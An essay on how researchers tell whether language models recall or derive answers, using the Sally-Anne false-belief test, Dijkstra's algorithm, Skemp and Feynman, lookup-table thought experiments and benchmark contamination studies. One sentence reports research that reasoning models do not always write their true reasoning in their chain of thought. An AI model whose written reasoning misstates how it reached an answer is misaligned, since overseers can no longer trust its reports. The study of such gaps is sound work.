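# Recall and understanding in language models, and whether reasoning requires a world model and a theory of mind

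## The two questions and their terms

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a person gives it. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude use this ability to answer questions, solve mathematical problems and write software. Researchers disagree about two related questions. The first is how to tell whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out. The second is whether anything that reasons well must also have a model of the world and a model of other minds, or whether a system can have one of these abilities without the others.

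A children's story from developmental psychology raises both questions. Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the sandwich under the couch. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? She will look on the table, because she did not see Anne move it and still believes it is there. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*) gave three versions of this story to several models, including Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1. They marked both the answers and the explanations, and every model got full marks.

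At least three explanations fit that result. The story is famous, so a model may have stored it together with its answer. Or the model may have learned a surface rule, such as "name the place where the first character put the thing", which works for stories of this shape without tracking belief. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes another shortcut, which relies on general knowledge learned in training rather than on the form of the test. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model could answer "kitchen" only because that is where forks usually are. Finally, the model may have kept track of where Sally thinks the sandwich is, separately from where it really is, and answered from her belief.

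De Haan and colleagues warn that the models may have scored perfectly because the story is famous. Some models wrote, in their reasoning before answering, that this was a classic false-belief test. The researchers doubt that recognition explains everything, since it would not account for recent models' progress on other kinds of social task, but the scores alone cannot show whether the models relied on it here.

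### Recall, derivation and understanding

Recall is producing an answer because training stored it or something very close to it. Derivation is producing an answer from the facts and principles that make it correct. In Sally's case, the facts are that she saw the sandwich on the table and did not see it go anywhere else, and the principle is that people search for a thing where they believe it is. A surface rule falls somewhere between recall and derivation. It can be applied to stories that were not in the training data, but it relies on a feature that only tends to accompany the right answer.

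Recall and understanding can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Hu and colleagues imagine a program that multiplies by looking up products in a table. Whenever it fails on a pair of numbers, it adds that pair and the correct product to the table. Over time it answers more questions correctly, although its method never changes. Recall is not a fault in itself. Most adults know by heart that seven times eight is fifty-six and could also work it out. The important questions are whether a system recalled the answer or worked it out, and whether it could have done the other.

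Understanding means grasping why an answer is correct, and it shows in knowing when the answer holds, when it fails and how to adapt it. Someone who understands why Sally looks on the table will change the answer if Sally watched the move through the window or Anne told her about it at the door, but will keep it if the story uses a hat instead of a sandwich. Whether a model also experiences anything is a separate question, which De Haan and colleagues consider beyond the scope of their paper. They treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. They add that it still makes sense to call a model's understanding unreal, because the lack of understanding shows in its responses.

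*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) draws a different distinction. It uses "memorization" only for near-exact reproduction of earlier text, and "comprehension" for learned associations that survive a change of wording. Its example is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. The association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option without a chain of steps. "Comprehension" in this sense is much closer to a surface rule than to understanding.

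### How training produces a language model

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common method that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation, which update each list with information from the tokens before it. The list for "bat", for instance, may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions, to make that token more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human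 raters' preferences between outputs.

This procedure does not favour derivation over recall. A model can get better at predicting the end of the Sally story by storing the story or by learning something about how people with outdated information behave, and either improvement lowers the error. The training objective fixes what the model must predict but not how, so it seems too quick to infer from the objective's simplicity that models only memorise patterns. Critics often make this inference, which Keller and Eisenmann reject as a misconception about optimisation.

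A reasoning model is trained further to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics or coding. They let it make many attempts and adjust its parameters so that attempts ending in a correct answer become more likely. In the basic form of this method, the reward depends on the final answer, so the method does not guarantee that the written steps produced that answer. De Haan and colleagues cite earlier research that found that reasoning models do not always include their true reasoning in what they write.

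### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others or oneself and to use these attributions to predict or explain behaviour. The term comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because people can use a system of inferences about them to predict what others will do.

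Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24, and all three errors were on the same problem. Premack and Woodruff ruled out that she had matched objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, because every tape contained all the objects. She might still have completed a sequence familiar from her own life, picked what she would do in the man's place, or understood that the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They favoured the last explanation but granted that the experiment could not show which of the three was right. More than two decades later, Call (2001) still described the answer as elusive, with some researchers holding that chimpanzees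 attribute mental states and others that they learn cues.

Part of the difficulty is that Sarah and the man in the cage faced the same facts. If a character's belief matches reality, a subject can predict the character's behaviour from reality alone and ignore the belief. The false-belief task prevents this by making the character's belief false. In the original version, by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983), a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and while he is out playing, his mother moves it to a drawer. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used the same puppet-play procedure with autistic children, and its simpler story of Sally and Anne became the standard one. The tester asks where Sally will look for the object, and also where it really is, to check that the child has followed the story. A harder version, the second-order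 task, asks what one character believes that another believes.

Most studies find that children pass at about four, and Leslie (1994) took this as evidence that they attribute a false belief to Sally and predict her behaviour from it. But children too can be right for a poor reason. *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reported research that puts reliable understanding at six or seven, because children can answer correctly without it when a story has only two hiding places. A child may reason only that Maxi missed the move and will therefore look in the wrong box. With two boxes, the wrong one can only be the empty one, which is the correct answer. With a third box, two are empty, so this reasoning no longer picks out the correct one.

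The psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti turned such worries into two criteria for a valid task, and de Haan and colleagues adopt both. The mental state must differ from the subject's own, and a simpler process must not be enough to succeed. The Sally-Anne story meets the first criterion by design. Whether it meets the second depends on who is taking the test and what they have seen before.

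### Reasoning and world models

Reasoning is reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps, each of which supports the next. Nwadike and colleagues define it more strictly and formally, as a kind of search. Starting from an input x, the system computes a first state s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, until it reaches a state sₖ that passes a test, H(x, sₖ) = 1. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results so far. A fixed sequence of three operations could therefore meet the first definition but not this one. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a single pass through a language model cannot carry out a search of unlimited length, because the model has a fixed number of layers. Writing out the steps gets around this limit, since the model can record its progress and continue from there.

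A world model is a system's internal representation of the states of some domain and how they change, which the system uses to predict or choose. A representation that never affects what the system does would not count. The domain can be as small as a chessboard, or a room with a table and a couch.

On one account, a theory of mind is just a world model of minds. Hu and colleagues describe the classical view, in which people have a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions and run it backwards to infer the mental state that probably caused an action they see. They also list proposals that people simulate another person with their own decision-making, or go straight from visible features to a mental state without such a model. So we shouldn't assume at the outset that evidence for one ability is evidence for the other.

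### Three senses of "requires"

Someone who claims that reasoning requires a world model or a theory of mind may mean any of three things.

The constitutive claim is that nothing could count as reasoning without a world model or, in the other version, without a theory of mind, much as nothing counts as a sale without a buyer. One system that reasons without the ability in question would refute the claim, but a defender can always reply that the system was not really reasoning, so the dispute depends heavily on how reasoning is defined. Nwadike and colleagues define it as a kind of search. They do not mention other minds in their definition, and they count looking up a file as a search of this kind. They do mention states and the transitions between them, which are part of what a world model requires. On this definition, the constitutive claim is therefore initially more plausible for world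 models than for theory of mind.

The developmental claim is that a learner cannot acquire reasoning without the other ability. It concerns a system's history, so different evidence bears on it, such as the order in which children acquire the two abilities and what happens to learners who never acquire one of them. Suppose an adult loses her theory of mind through a brain injury but still reasons well. Her case refutes the constitutive claim but not the developmental one, because she may have needed a theory of mind to learn to reason. A system that reasons but never had a theory of mind counts against both claims, though a narrower developmental claim might still hold for children and fail for machines.

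The more modest, practical claim is that the abilities are hard to separate in systems that learn from human text. People write constantly about what other people want, know and get wrong, and the same pages contain their arguments and explanations, so a model may learn the abilities together and use shared machinery for them. This claim is a matter of degree, and a file-search program is not a counterexample to it, because such a program did not learn from human text. Researchers can gather evidence on the claim through ablation, in which they disable part of a model and see which abilities suffer, and through training experiments, in which they strengthen or withhold one ability and measure the other. If ablation impairs both a model's false-belief answers and its arithmetic, the two may share machinery, or the ablation may have damaged the model generally. Disabling an equally large part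 elsewhere as a control helps to distinguish these explanations.

### Why the questions belong together

All of this evidence depends on tests, and a test that a model can pass by recall shows nothing about whether it has a theory of mind or a world model. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead is supposed to show that it recognises itself by touching its forehead when it looks in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself.

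A language model can acquire the rule by accident through contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in its training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two degrees. If the training data include the test items themselves, a test of reasoning becomes a test of memory. If they include thousands of similar problems but not the test items, the model may still rely on familiarity. Someone who has seen three school mathematics questions may have to think about the fourth, while someone who has seen ten thousand may answer the next one by habit.

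The same problem affects any attempt to show that a model can have one of these abilities without another. A model that does well in mathematics and badly on false-belief stories appears to reason without a theory of mind, but only if it derived its mathematical answers. If it recalled them, the case provides no evidence about reasoning.

We can also set the standard too high. Hu and colleagues separate two standards that researchers often conflate: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it computes them in the same way. They trace much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models to this confusion. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) notes that the disagreement continues. Ruling out recall requires less than showing that a model's computation is human-like. A model might derive Sally's behaviour from what she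 saw and believes, but do so in a way that no human brain does.

Researchers should interpret failures as carefully as successes. In one altered story, a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". A model that predicts the character will believe the label may be unable to reason about beliefs, or it may have failed to infer that people can see through clear plastic, which is a gap in its model of the physical world. Hu and colleagues recommend that test designers state such extra demands, add control questions to check whether the model can meet them, and test people on the same items instead of assuming they would make no mistakes.

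## Memorised answers and derived answers

It is hard to say what a person must know to understand why Sally will look on the table, because nobody has an exact list of the conditions under which she will. Mathematical methods are clearer cases, because people can state the conditions under which they work and prove that they do. One example is Edsger Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, published in 1959. Its code is short enough to memorise, and a few sentences can explain why it works.

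### Two students of Dijkstra's algorithm

The algorithm works on a graph, which can be pictured as places joined by one-way roads, each with a length. The roads are the graph's edges. The algorithm finds the shortest distance from a starting place to every other place. It keeps a provisional distance for each place, the length of the best route it has found so far, and repeats two steps. First, it settles the unsettled place with the smallest provisional distance, which means that it will never change that distance again. Then it follows each road out of that place and lowers the provisional distance at the far end if the new route is shorter.

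Suppose the road from A to B has length 4, A to C has length 1 and C to B has length 2. Starting from A, the provisional distances are 4 for B and 1 for C, so the algorithm settles C at 1. The route to B through C has length 1 + 2 = 3, which is shorter than 4, so the algorithm settles B at 3.

One student has memorised the code and can run it on any graph. Another also knows why it is safe to settle a place so early. When the algorithm settles a place at distance d, every other unsettled place has a provisional distance of at least d. Any route not yet considered must first pass through one of those places, so it is already at least d long when it gets there, and the rest of the journey cannot make it shorter. This argument depends on extending a path never improving it, which is true for ordinary roads because no length is negative.

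In an ordinary exam the two students get the same marks. A difference appears when the numbers are costs and one road pays the traveller, for example with A to B = 2, A to C = 5 and C to B = −4. The algorithm settles B at 2, because 2 is less than 5, and then settles C at 5. The route through C reaches B at 5 − 4 = 1, but B is already settled, so the algorithm keeps the answer 2 although the lowest cost is 1. The first student hands in this wrong answer, with no warning from the code. Course notes from the University of Washington show the same failure in a slightly larger graph, where the algorithm finds a path of cost 5 and never checks one of cost 4.

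In another version, each number is the probability that a link in a communication network works. If links fail independently, a path's reliability is the product of its links' probabilities, and the task is to find the most reliable path. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for A to B, 0.9 for A to C and 0.8 for C to B. The method now multiplies where it used to add, and settles the place with the largest number instead of the smallest. It settles C at 0.9, raises B from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and correctly settles B there. Multiplying by a probability never makes a number larger, so extending a path still cannot improve it.

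The method also finds the widest path for a lorry. A path is only as wide as its narrowest road, so adding a road never widens it. If A to B is 3 metres wide, A to C is 5 and C to B is 4, the algorithm settles C at 5 and then B at 4, through C.

The second student can say in advance that the last two changes are safe and the negative cost is not. The first student cannot tell, and the problem's appearance is misleading. The reliability version changes two operations in the code and is harmless, while a single minus sign removes the guarantee. The second student can also judge proposed repairs. Adding 4 to every cost leaves none negative, but the repair fails because it adds 4 to the direct route, which has one road, and 8 to the route through C, which has two. The direct route then costs 6 and the route through C costs 9, so the algorithm wrongly picks the direct route.

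This test is imperfect. Many textbooks warn against negative edges, so a student or a language model may have memorised the warning along with the code. A negative edge also doesn't always cause an error. If A to C were 1 instead of 5, the algorithm would settle C first and correctly find B at −3. One right answer on a changed problem is therefore weak evidence, and researchers have had to design sets of changed problems more carefully.

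### Skemp, Feynman and Yudkowsky

In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, the mathematics educator Skemp (1976) argued that teachers were using the word "understanding" for two different things. Relational understanding is knowing both what to do and why. Instrumental understanding is knowing a rule and being able to use it. Skemp had earlier dismissed this second kind as "rules without reasons". He credited the distinction to Stieg Mellin-Olsen, a colleague in Bergen.

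Skemp's examples show how a correct rule gives wrong answers outside its range. A student teacher asked a class for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards, and the children answered 300 square centimetres. When he asked why it was not 300 square yards, they told him that area is always in square centimetres. Another pupil had learned to multiply decimals by ignoring the points, multiplying the whole numbers, and putting the point back so that the number of decimal places matched the total in the question. He used the same method for division and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6, when the correct answer is 8. Skemp did not think the boy was stupid. He had extended a method that had always worked, without understanding why it worked and therefore where it would fail.

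Skemp compared the two kinds of knowledge to two ways of knowing a town. A visitor may learn a few fixed routes, such as from the lodgings to the office, and be lost after one wrong turn. Someone with a mental map can work out a new route from anywhere on it. But someone watching a person walk from A to B cannot tell which kind of knowledge that person is using. Skemp concluded that a pupil's written exam answers are likewise poor evidence of the thinking behind them, and that it is better to talk with the pupil. His classroom anecdotes show that a pupil can have one kind of knowledge without the other, but not how often this happens.

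*The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America* (Feynman, 1963) describes advanced students in Brazil who could recite Brewster's law, which gives the angle at which light reflected from a material is completely polarised. When the physicist Richard Feynman, who was teaching them, asked what would happen if he turned a polarising filter while looking through it at sunlight reflected from the bay outside, nobody knew. He compared the students to a book whose index lists "Brewster's Law" but not "sun reflecting on bay".

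A person can derive an answer and still not know what it applies to, as in a more puzzling story that Feynman told in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (1997). At an oral entrance exam, a candidate said that light passing at an angle through a sheet of material comes out parallel to its original path but displaced, and he worked out by how much. Feynman then asked him what would happen to the image of something on the table if he looked at it through a glass book and tilted the book. The candidate said that the image would turn by twice the angle, which is the rule for a mirror. He had apparently derived the displacement without recognising that a glass book is also a sheet of material.

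Some students in Feynman's classes may have stayed silent for social reasons, since he also reported that students who asked questions risked ridicule. But reluctance to speak does not explain why the class was surprised when the reflection brightened and dimmed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, turned the distinction into a test in *Truly Part Of You*. People can ask themselves whether they could regenerate a piece of knowledge if it were deleted from their minds. A program that has stored "seven plus six equals thirteen" and loses the entry needs a person to type it in again, but someone who can count can work out the answer. The test gets stricter as more knowledge is deleted. Someone who loses every proof of Pythagoras' theorem might find a new one, but someone who loses the theorem as well would also have to notice that there was something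 to prove.

The second student could pass this test with Dijkstra's algorithm. Suppose she forgets the code but remembers the task and the fact that extending a path never makes it shorter. She can reason that the nearest place she has not settled must already have its final distance. She can then rebuild the algorithm by settling that place, checking the roads leading out of it, and repeating.

It is hard to verify that an answer was regenerated rather than remembered. A commenter on the essay described reconstructing the solution of a quadratic equation to help their daughter with algebra, and could not tell how much faint memories had guided the work. The same doubt arises whenever a language model produces a proof that appears on thousands of web pages.

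### A scale from recall to re-derivation

Sorting people into those who recall and those who understand is too coarse. Skemp's pupil who divided decimals had more than a stored answer, and a student who knows the code and the warning about negative edges has more than the code. At least five levels are worth distinguishing.

| Level | What the student has | A change that exposes its limit |
|---|---|---|
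| Verbatim recall | The answer for one graph in a textbook | Any change in a length that alters the answer |
| Filled-in template | "Take the direct road or the detour through C, whichever is shorter" | A fourth place on the map |
| Stored procedure | The code | A negative length, which the student accepts without comment |
| Procedure with known conditions | The code and the warning "no negative lengths" | A link that amplifies a signal |
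| Re-derivation | The reason, from which the student can rebuild the code and its conditions | A problem in which the reason itself no longer holds |

The amplifier example separates the top two levels. Suppose the task is to find the strongest signal from A to B, and each link multiplies the signal's strength by a factor: A to B = 0.9, A to C = 0.8 and C to B = 1.5. A student who relies on the memorised warning about negative numbers uses the algorithm, because none of these factors is negative. The algorithm settles B at 0.9 and misses the route through C, which delivers 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. A student who knows the reason for the warning sees at once that the algorithm can fail here, because a factor above 1 means that extending a path can improve it.

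Someone who knows the reason for a warning can also see when it is too strict. A negative cost on a road out of the starting place does no harm if no route leads back there, though the memorised rule forbids it. Each route uses such a road only once, at the beginning, and every later extension still adds to the cost.

A higher level does not mean a better score on every question. In the graph with the negative weight, the template compares 2 with 5 − 4 = 1 and gives the right answer, while the code gives the wrong one. To place a student or a model on the scale, a tester needs to see where it succeeds and fails across several kinds of change.

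Some questions can only be answered from memory. A team at Google DeepMind calls a task pure memorisation if earlier examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing which basketball team LeBron James plays for is little help in working out which one Donovan Mitchell plays for. The researchers call mixed tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb". Most English plurals add "s", for example, but a speaker has to memorise "children" separately. A model has to recall which team a player is on, so it would be odd to count that recall against its understanding.

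Training can also change where a model falls on the scale. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and colleagues (2022) in which the same kind of network, trained on the same data, learned either a solution that worked only on the training examples or one that also worked on new examples, depending on the training settings. In some runs the network learned the second kind of solution only after a long delay, which researchers call grokking. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a model's architecture whether it memorised a particular task.

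### Measuring dependence on a training example

Yudkowsky's deletion test has a counterpart in machine learning. Researchers cannot easily delete one fact from a finished model, but they can train models with and without a particular example and compare them. Zhang and colleagues (2023) called the difference counterfactual memorisation. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, restate the definition, which in simplified notation is:

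mem(x) = E[accuracy on x | x in the training data] − E[accuracy on x | x not in the training data]

Here x is the example, and E is the average over many models, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Suppose researchers train twenty models, and x is in the training data of ten. If those ten answer x correctly 90 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent, then mem(x) = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which means the models mostly needed to have seen the question to answer it correctly. If the figures for another question are 95 and 93 per cent, the score is 0.02, and having seen that question made almost no difference.

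A model can reproduce a passage from its training data word for word without having memorised it. Many researchers count any such passage as memorised, a mistake that the measure corrects. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". That exact sentence may be in the training data, but the model could have produced the name without it, because "John Doe" is a common placeholder.

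A low score shows that success did not depend on seeing the example, but it does not show that the model derived its answer. If researchers remove a question from the training data but leave close paraphrases of it, models can still recall the answer, and the score will be low. The score would also be low for the student who has memorised the code for Dijkstra's algorithm but cannot say why it works, because she solves a new graph as well as one she has practised on. A model may also be able to work out an answer that it has stored. Models trained without the example would then succeed by derivation and models trained with it by recall, so the difference between their results would be close to zero.

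High scores are ambiguous as well, because they can reflect desirable learning from an example. If x is the only problem in the data that illustrates a certain principle, a model that learns the principle from x will do much better than one that never saw x.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. Tiwari and colleagues tested 50 passages and had to retrain a small model of 124 million parameters separately for each one. Nobody could retrain a model as large as those companies now sell for every question in a benchmark. Tiwari and colleagues therefore propose a criterion that needs no retraining. It compares the probability of a continuation after its original opening with its average probability after many openings drawn at random from the training data. If the continuation is likely after any opening, the model has probably learned a common phrase. On the 50 passages,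 this measure correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, between 55 and 90 per cent of the passages that the usual method would count as memorised failed the new criterion.

That is a large correction to estimates of copied text, but it is little help in telling whether an answer was derived. The answer "12" is likely after "7 + 5 =" and much less likely after a random opening, so the criterion would classify it as memorised whether the model had stored the sum or added the numbers.

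### Lookup tables and the Chinese room

Two thought experiments test the distinction further. The philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine built to pass an hour's typed conversation with a human judge. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block supposes that programmers have listed every sensible one. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. The machine would answer as well as a person, but Block concludes that it has no intelligence of its own and that any intelligence its answers show belongs to the programmers.

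If the judge asks about negative edges, amplifiers or widest paths, Block's machine gives the right reply because the programmers foresaw the question. It shows every outward sign of re-derivation while using only verbatim recall, and no behavioural test that fits into the hour can expose it. The ability to handle changes is therefore evidence of understanding but not the same thing. The difference lies in how the machine produces its replies, and deleting a line from its list would reveal it, because the machine could not restore that line from the others.

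No real system could handle open-ended input by looking up stored replies. With 30 characters to choose from, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ possible messages of 100 characters, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A language model has far too few parameters to store a reply to each message, so if it does well on a wide range of new ones, it must use something more general than a list, though that could still be a set of templates and rules of thumb. This argument doesn't apply to a fixed benchmark of a few thousand questions, which fits easily into a table.

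Describing a neural network as a lookup table doesn't show that it works by looking up answers. The Google DeepMind team points out that, for any finite set of inputs, a table listing the output for each input describes a network exactly. This is true even of a network that recognises handwritten digits by detecting edges.

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is about a different kind of understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he writes replies by following the rules for matching and rearranging the characters. They take the replies for those of a native speaker, but the man understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man does everything that a computer would do. Critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and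 that the whole system of man, rules and paper may understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still not know what the words mean.

The room's place on the scale depends on the rulebook. If the rulebook lists a reply to every question, the room is a slow version of Block's machine, but if it contains rules for adding up distances and finding the nearest place, the room derives its answers about routes, whatever the man knows. Searle would deny understanding in both cases because his argument applies to any program, so the argument can't distinguish recall from derivation. He denies that symbols have meaning for the system that handles them, but a system could lack that and still track exactly when an answer holds.

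Feynman's students are only a partial parallel to the man in the room. They knew the words without connecting them to the water, but this showed as soon as Feynman pointed at the bay. A closer parallel is a test that Yudkowsky takes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Programs of the 1970s represented facts in forms such as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). McDermott advised programmers to replace some of the names with arbitrary codes such as G1073 and see whether they still admired the program. If nobody can then tell what the codes stand for, the English labels had supplied the meaning, and only to human readers.

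### Objections to the distinction

Recall does not distinguish models from people, because people memorise too, often with good reason. Skemp observed that even mathematicians who know the reasons often work by rule, because it is quicker and more reliable. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay never learned the nines in the multiplication table, because he had noticed that 9 × 8 is 70 + 2 and that the other products follow the same pattern. As an adult he was still slightly slower with nines. The distinction between memorised and derived answers is still useful, because a tester who wants to predict how a schoolchild or a model will do on unfamiliar problems needs to know whether the good marks came from stored answers.

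Another objection is that people and models also learn the rules by which they derive answers, so derivation is only recall of something more abstract. The second student did have to learn addition, and Yudkowsky's test has no natural stopping point, since no one could rebuild anything if enough were deleted. But a learned rule can produce answers that were never learned. A student who learned to add from a few hundred sums can add numbers that appeared in none of them. Reasoning also requires applying rules, not just storing them. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 with a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts every premise of an argument, and every rule that Achilles writes down as a further premise, but still declines to draw the conclusion. The objection does show that a claim of derivation is incomplete unless it includes the facts and rules the system started from, because a "rule"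 that covers only one question is a stored answer.

Understanding comes in degrees, and the second student's knowledge has a gap. Suppose the train from A to C costs 3, while going through D costs 2 + 2 = 4. The onward train from C to B costs 5, but only 1 for passengers who came through D. Every fare is positive, so extending a path never makes it cheaper, and she expects the algorithm to work. It settles C at 3, discards the more expensive route through D, and reaches B at 8, although the cheapest journey costs 4 + 1 = 5. The algorithm also requires that the cheaper of two routes to a place stays cheaper when both are extended in the same way, which she had taken for granted. This is a reason to describe what someone understands by listing the changes they can handle, instead of saying only that they do or don't understand. She still understands more than the first student, because once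 she sees what went wrong, she can fix it by treating "C, arriving through D" and "C, arriving directly" as two separate places. The algorithm then settles B at 5.

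## Testing for recall by changing the problem

Researchers test language models with changed problems, like those that distinguished the two students of Dijkstra's algorithm. They take a problem that a model can solve, change it, and check whether the model can solve the new version.

### Five kinds of change

A simple school problem is "Mia has 12 apples and gives 5 to Tom. How many does she have left?" The table lists five ways to change it and, for each, what should happen if a model recalled the original answer, 7, or derived it.

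| Change | Example | Recall predicts | Derivation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Tom gets 5 of Mia's 12 apples. How many does she keep? | Possible failure, because the text no longer matches | 7 |
| New facts | Mia starts with 14 apples | 7, or a guess | 9 |
| New rules | The numbers are in base 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Disguise | Zeb has 12 plims and gives 5 to Orrin | Possible failure, because nothing looks familiar | 7 |
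| New problem | One that nobody had written before the training cut-off, the date when the model's training data end | Failure | The same success rate as on older problems of equal difficulty |

In base 8, "12" stands for one eight and two ones, which makes ten, and ten minus five is five.

Changing the facts of a problem reveals more than rewording it, because a model that relies on recall should give the original answer. If Mia now starts with 14 apples and the model still says she has 7 left, it has probably repeated a stored answer. A failure on a reworded problem could have many other causes. But changing the facts only detects stored answers. A model that has memorised the procedure for subtracting in base 10 can handle 14 apples or 14,000, so researchers have to change the rules to test whether it can do more than follow that procedure.

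Translation changes a problem's wording drastically, but a model's failure on the translated problem can have more than one explanation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models based on DeepSeek's R1 the same 250 school problems in 11 languages. They cut off the models' written reasoning at different points and asked for an answer. The largest model's average accuracy across these points was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. It may have recalled some of the English answers, or it may just have understood Swahili less well.

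Researchers can also change a problem and then undo the change. In *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a question, answers it again after one of the facts is changed, and answers a third time after a further change restores the original. The first and third answers should match even if both are wrong, so researchers don't need to know the correct answer to the changed question. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, most of the models tested were right more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. This evidence is indirect and comes from fairly small models. A model could be inconsistent because it lost track of the two changes, without having memorised anything. In the basic version, it also writes all three answers in one response, so it could be consistent by copying its first answer.

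### When the changed problem is harder

A lower score on changed problems is not enough to show recall, because the changed problems may be harder. The new numbers may need more carrying, or the new names may be harder to keep apart.

Human scores can be used to correct for any extra difficulty in the changed problems. In an invented example, a model scores 90 per cent on a set of problems and 84 per cent on changed versions, a drop of 6 points. People who have seen neither set score 88 per cent and 85 per cent, a drop of 3 points. If the extra difficulty lowers the model's score as much as it lowers people's, it accounts for 3 of the model's 6 points, leaving 3 to explain.

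Those 3 points are not yet a measure of recall. If each set has 200 problems and the two results are independent, the model's drop has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so they could easily be due to chance. A change may also add different amounts of difficulty for people and models. Long numbers strain human memory, for example, while a model has access to every digit in the problem. People also rely on recall. Adults have practised arithmetic in base 10 for years, so part of their drop in base 8 would come from habit, and subtracting it would hide some of the effect the researchers are looking for.

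It also matters whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of error rates. In the invented example, the model's error rate rises from 10 to 16 per cent, a factor of 1.6, while people's rises from 12 to 15 per cent, a factor of 1.25. For a model that rarely makes mistakes, a drop of a few points in accuracy can mean that its errors have nearly doubled.

### New problems and a contaminated benchmark

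Competitions that set new questions every year provide problems written after a model's training cut-off. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils. People did better on the 2025 questions, which suggests that those questions were slightly easier, but the models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, did worse on them. This would be expected if the 2024 questions were in the training data, although a few dozen questions are weak evidence.

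Researchers can also write new problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a private set of about 1,200 problems that human writers produced to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that gave a high probability to the text of the original questions, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This correlation makes memorisation a better explanation than difficulty, because harder problems would not cause larger drops specifically in the models most familiar with the old ones. But the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with the largest drops solved many problems that they could not have seen, so memorisation accounted for only a minor part of their GSM8K scores.

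Contamination is well documented in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real software problems from public code repositories. A model has to write a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. The original fixes are also public, so they can end up in training data. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

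OpenAI also examined 138 of the problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. On those problems, a model that wrote its own correct fix could still fail, which gave an advantage to models that remembered the original fix.

### Changing the numbers and the rules

Writing new problems by hand is slow. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 of the GSM8K problems into templates, so that a program could produce many versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Models' scores varied from one set of versions to another, and fell when the numbers changed. A model that had derived the original answers should have handled most of these changes, though larger numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

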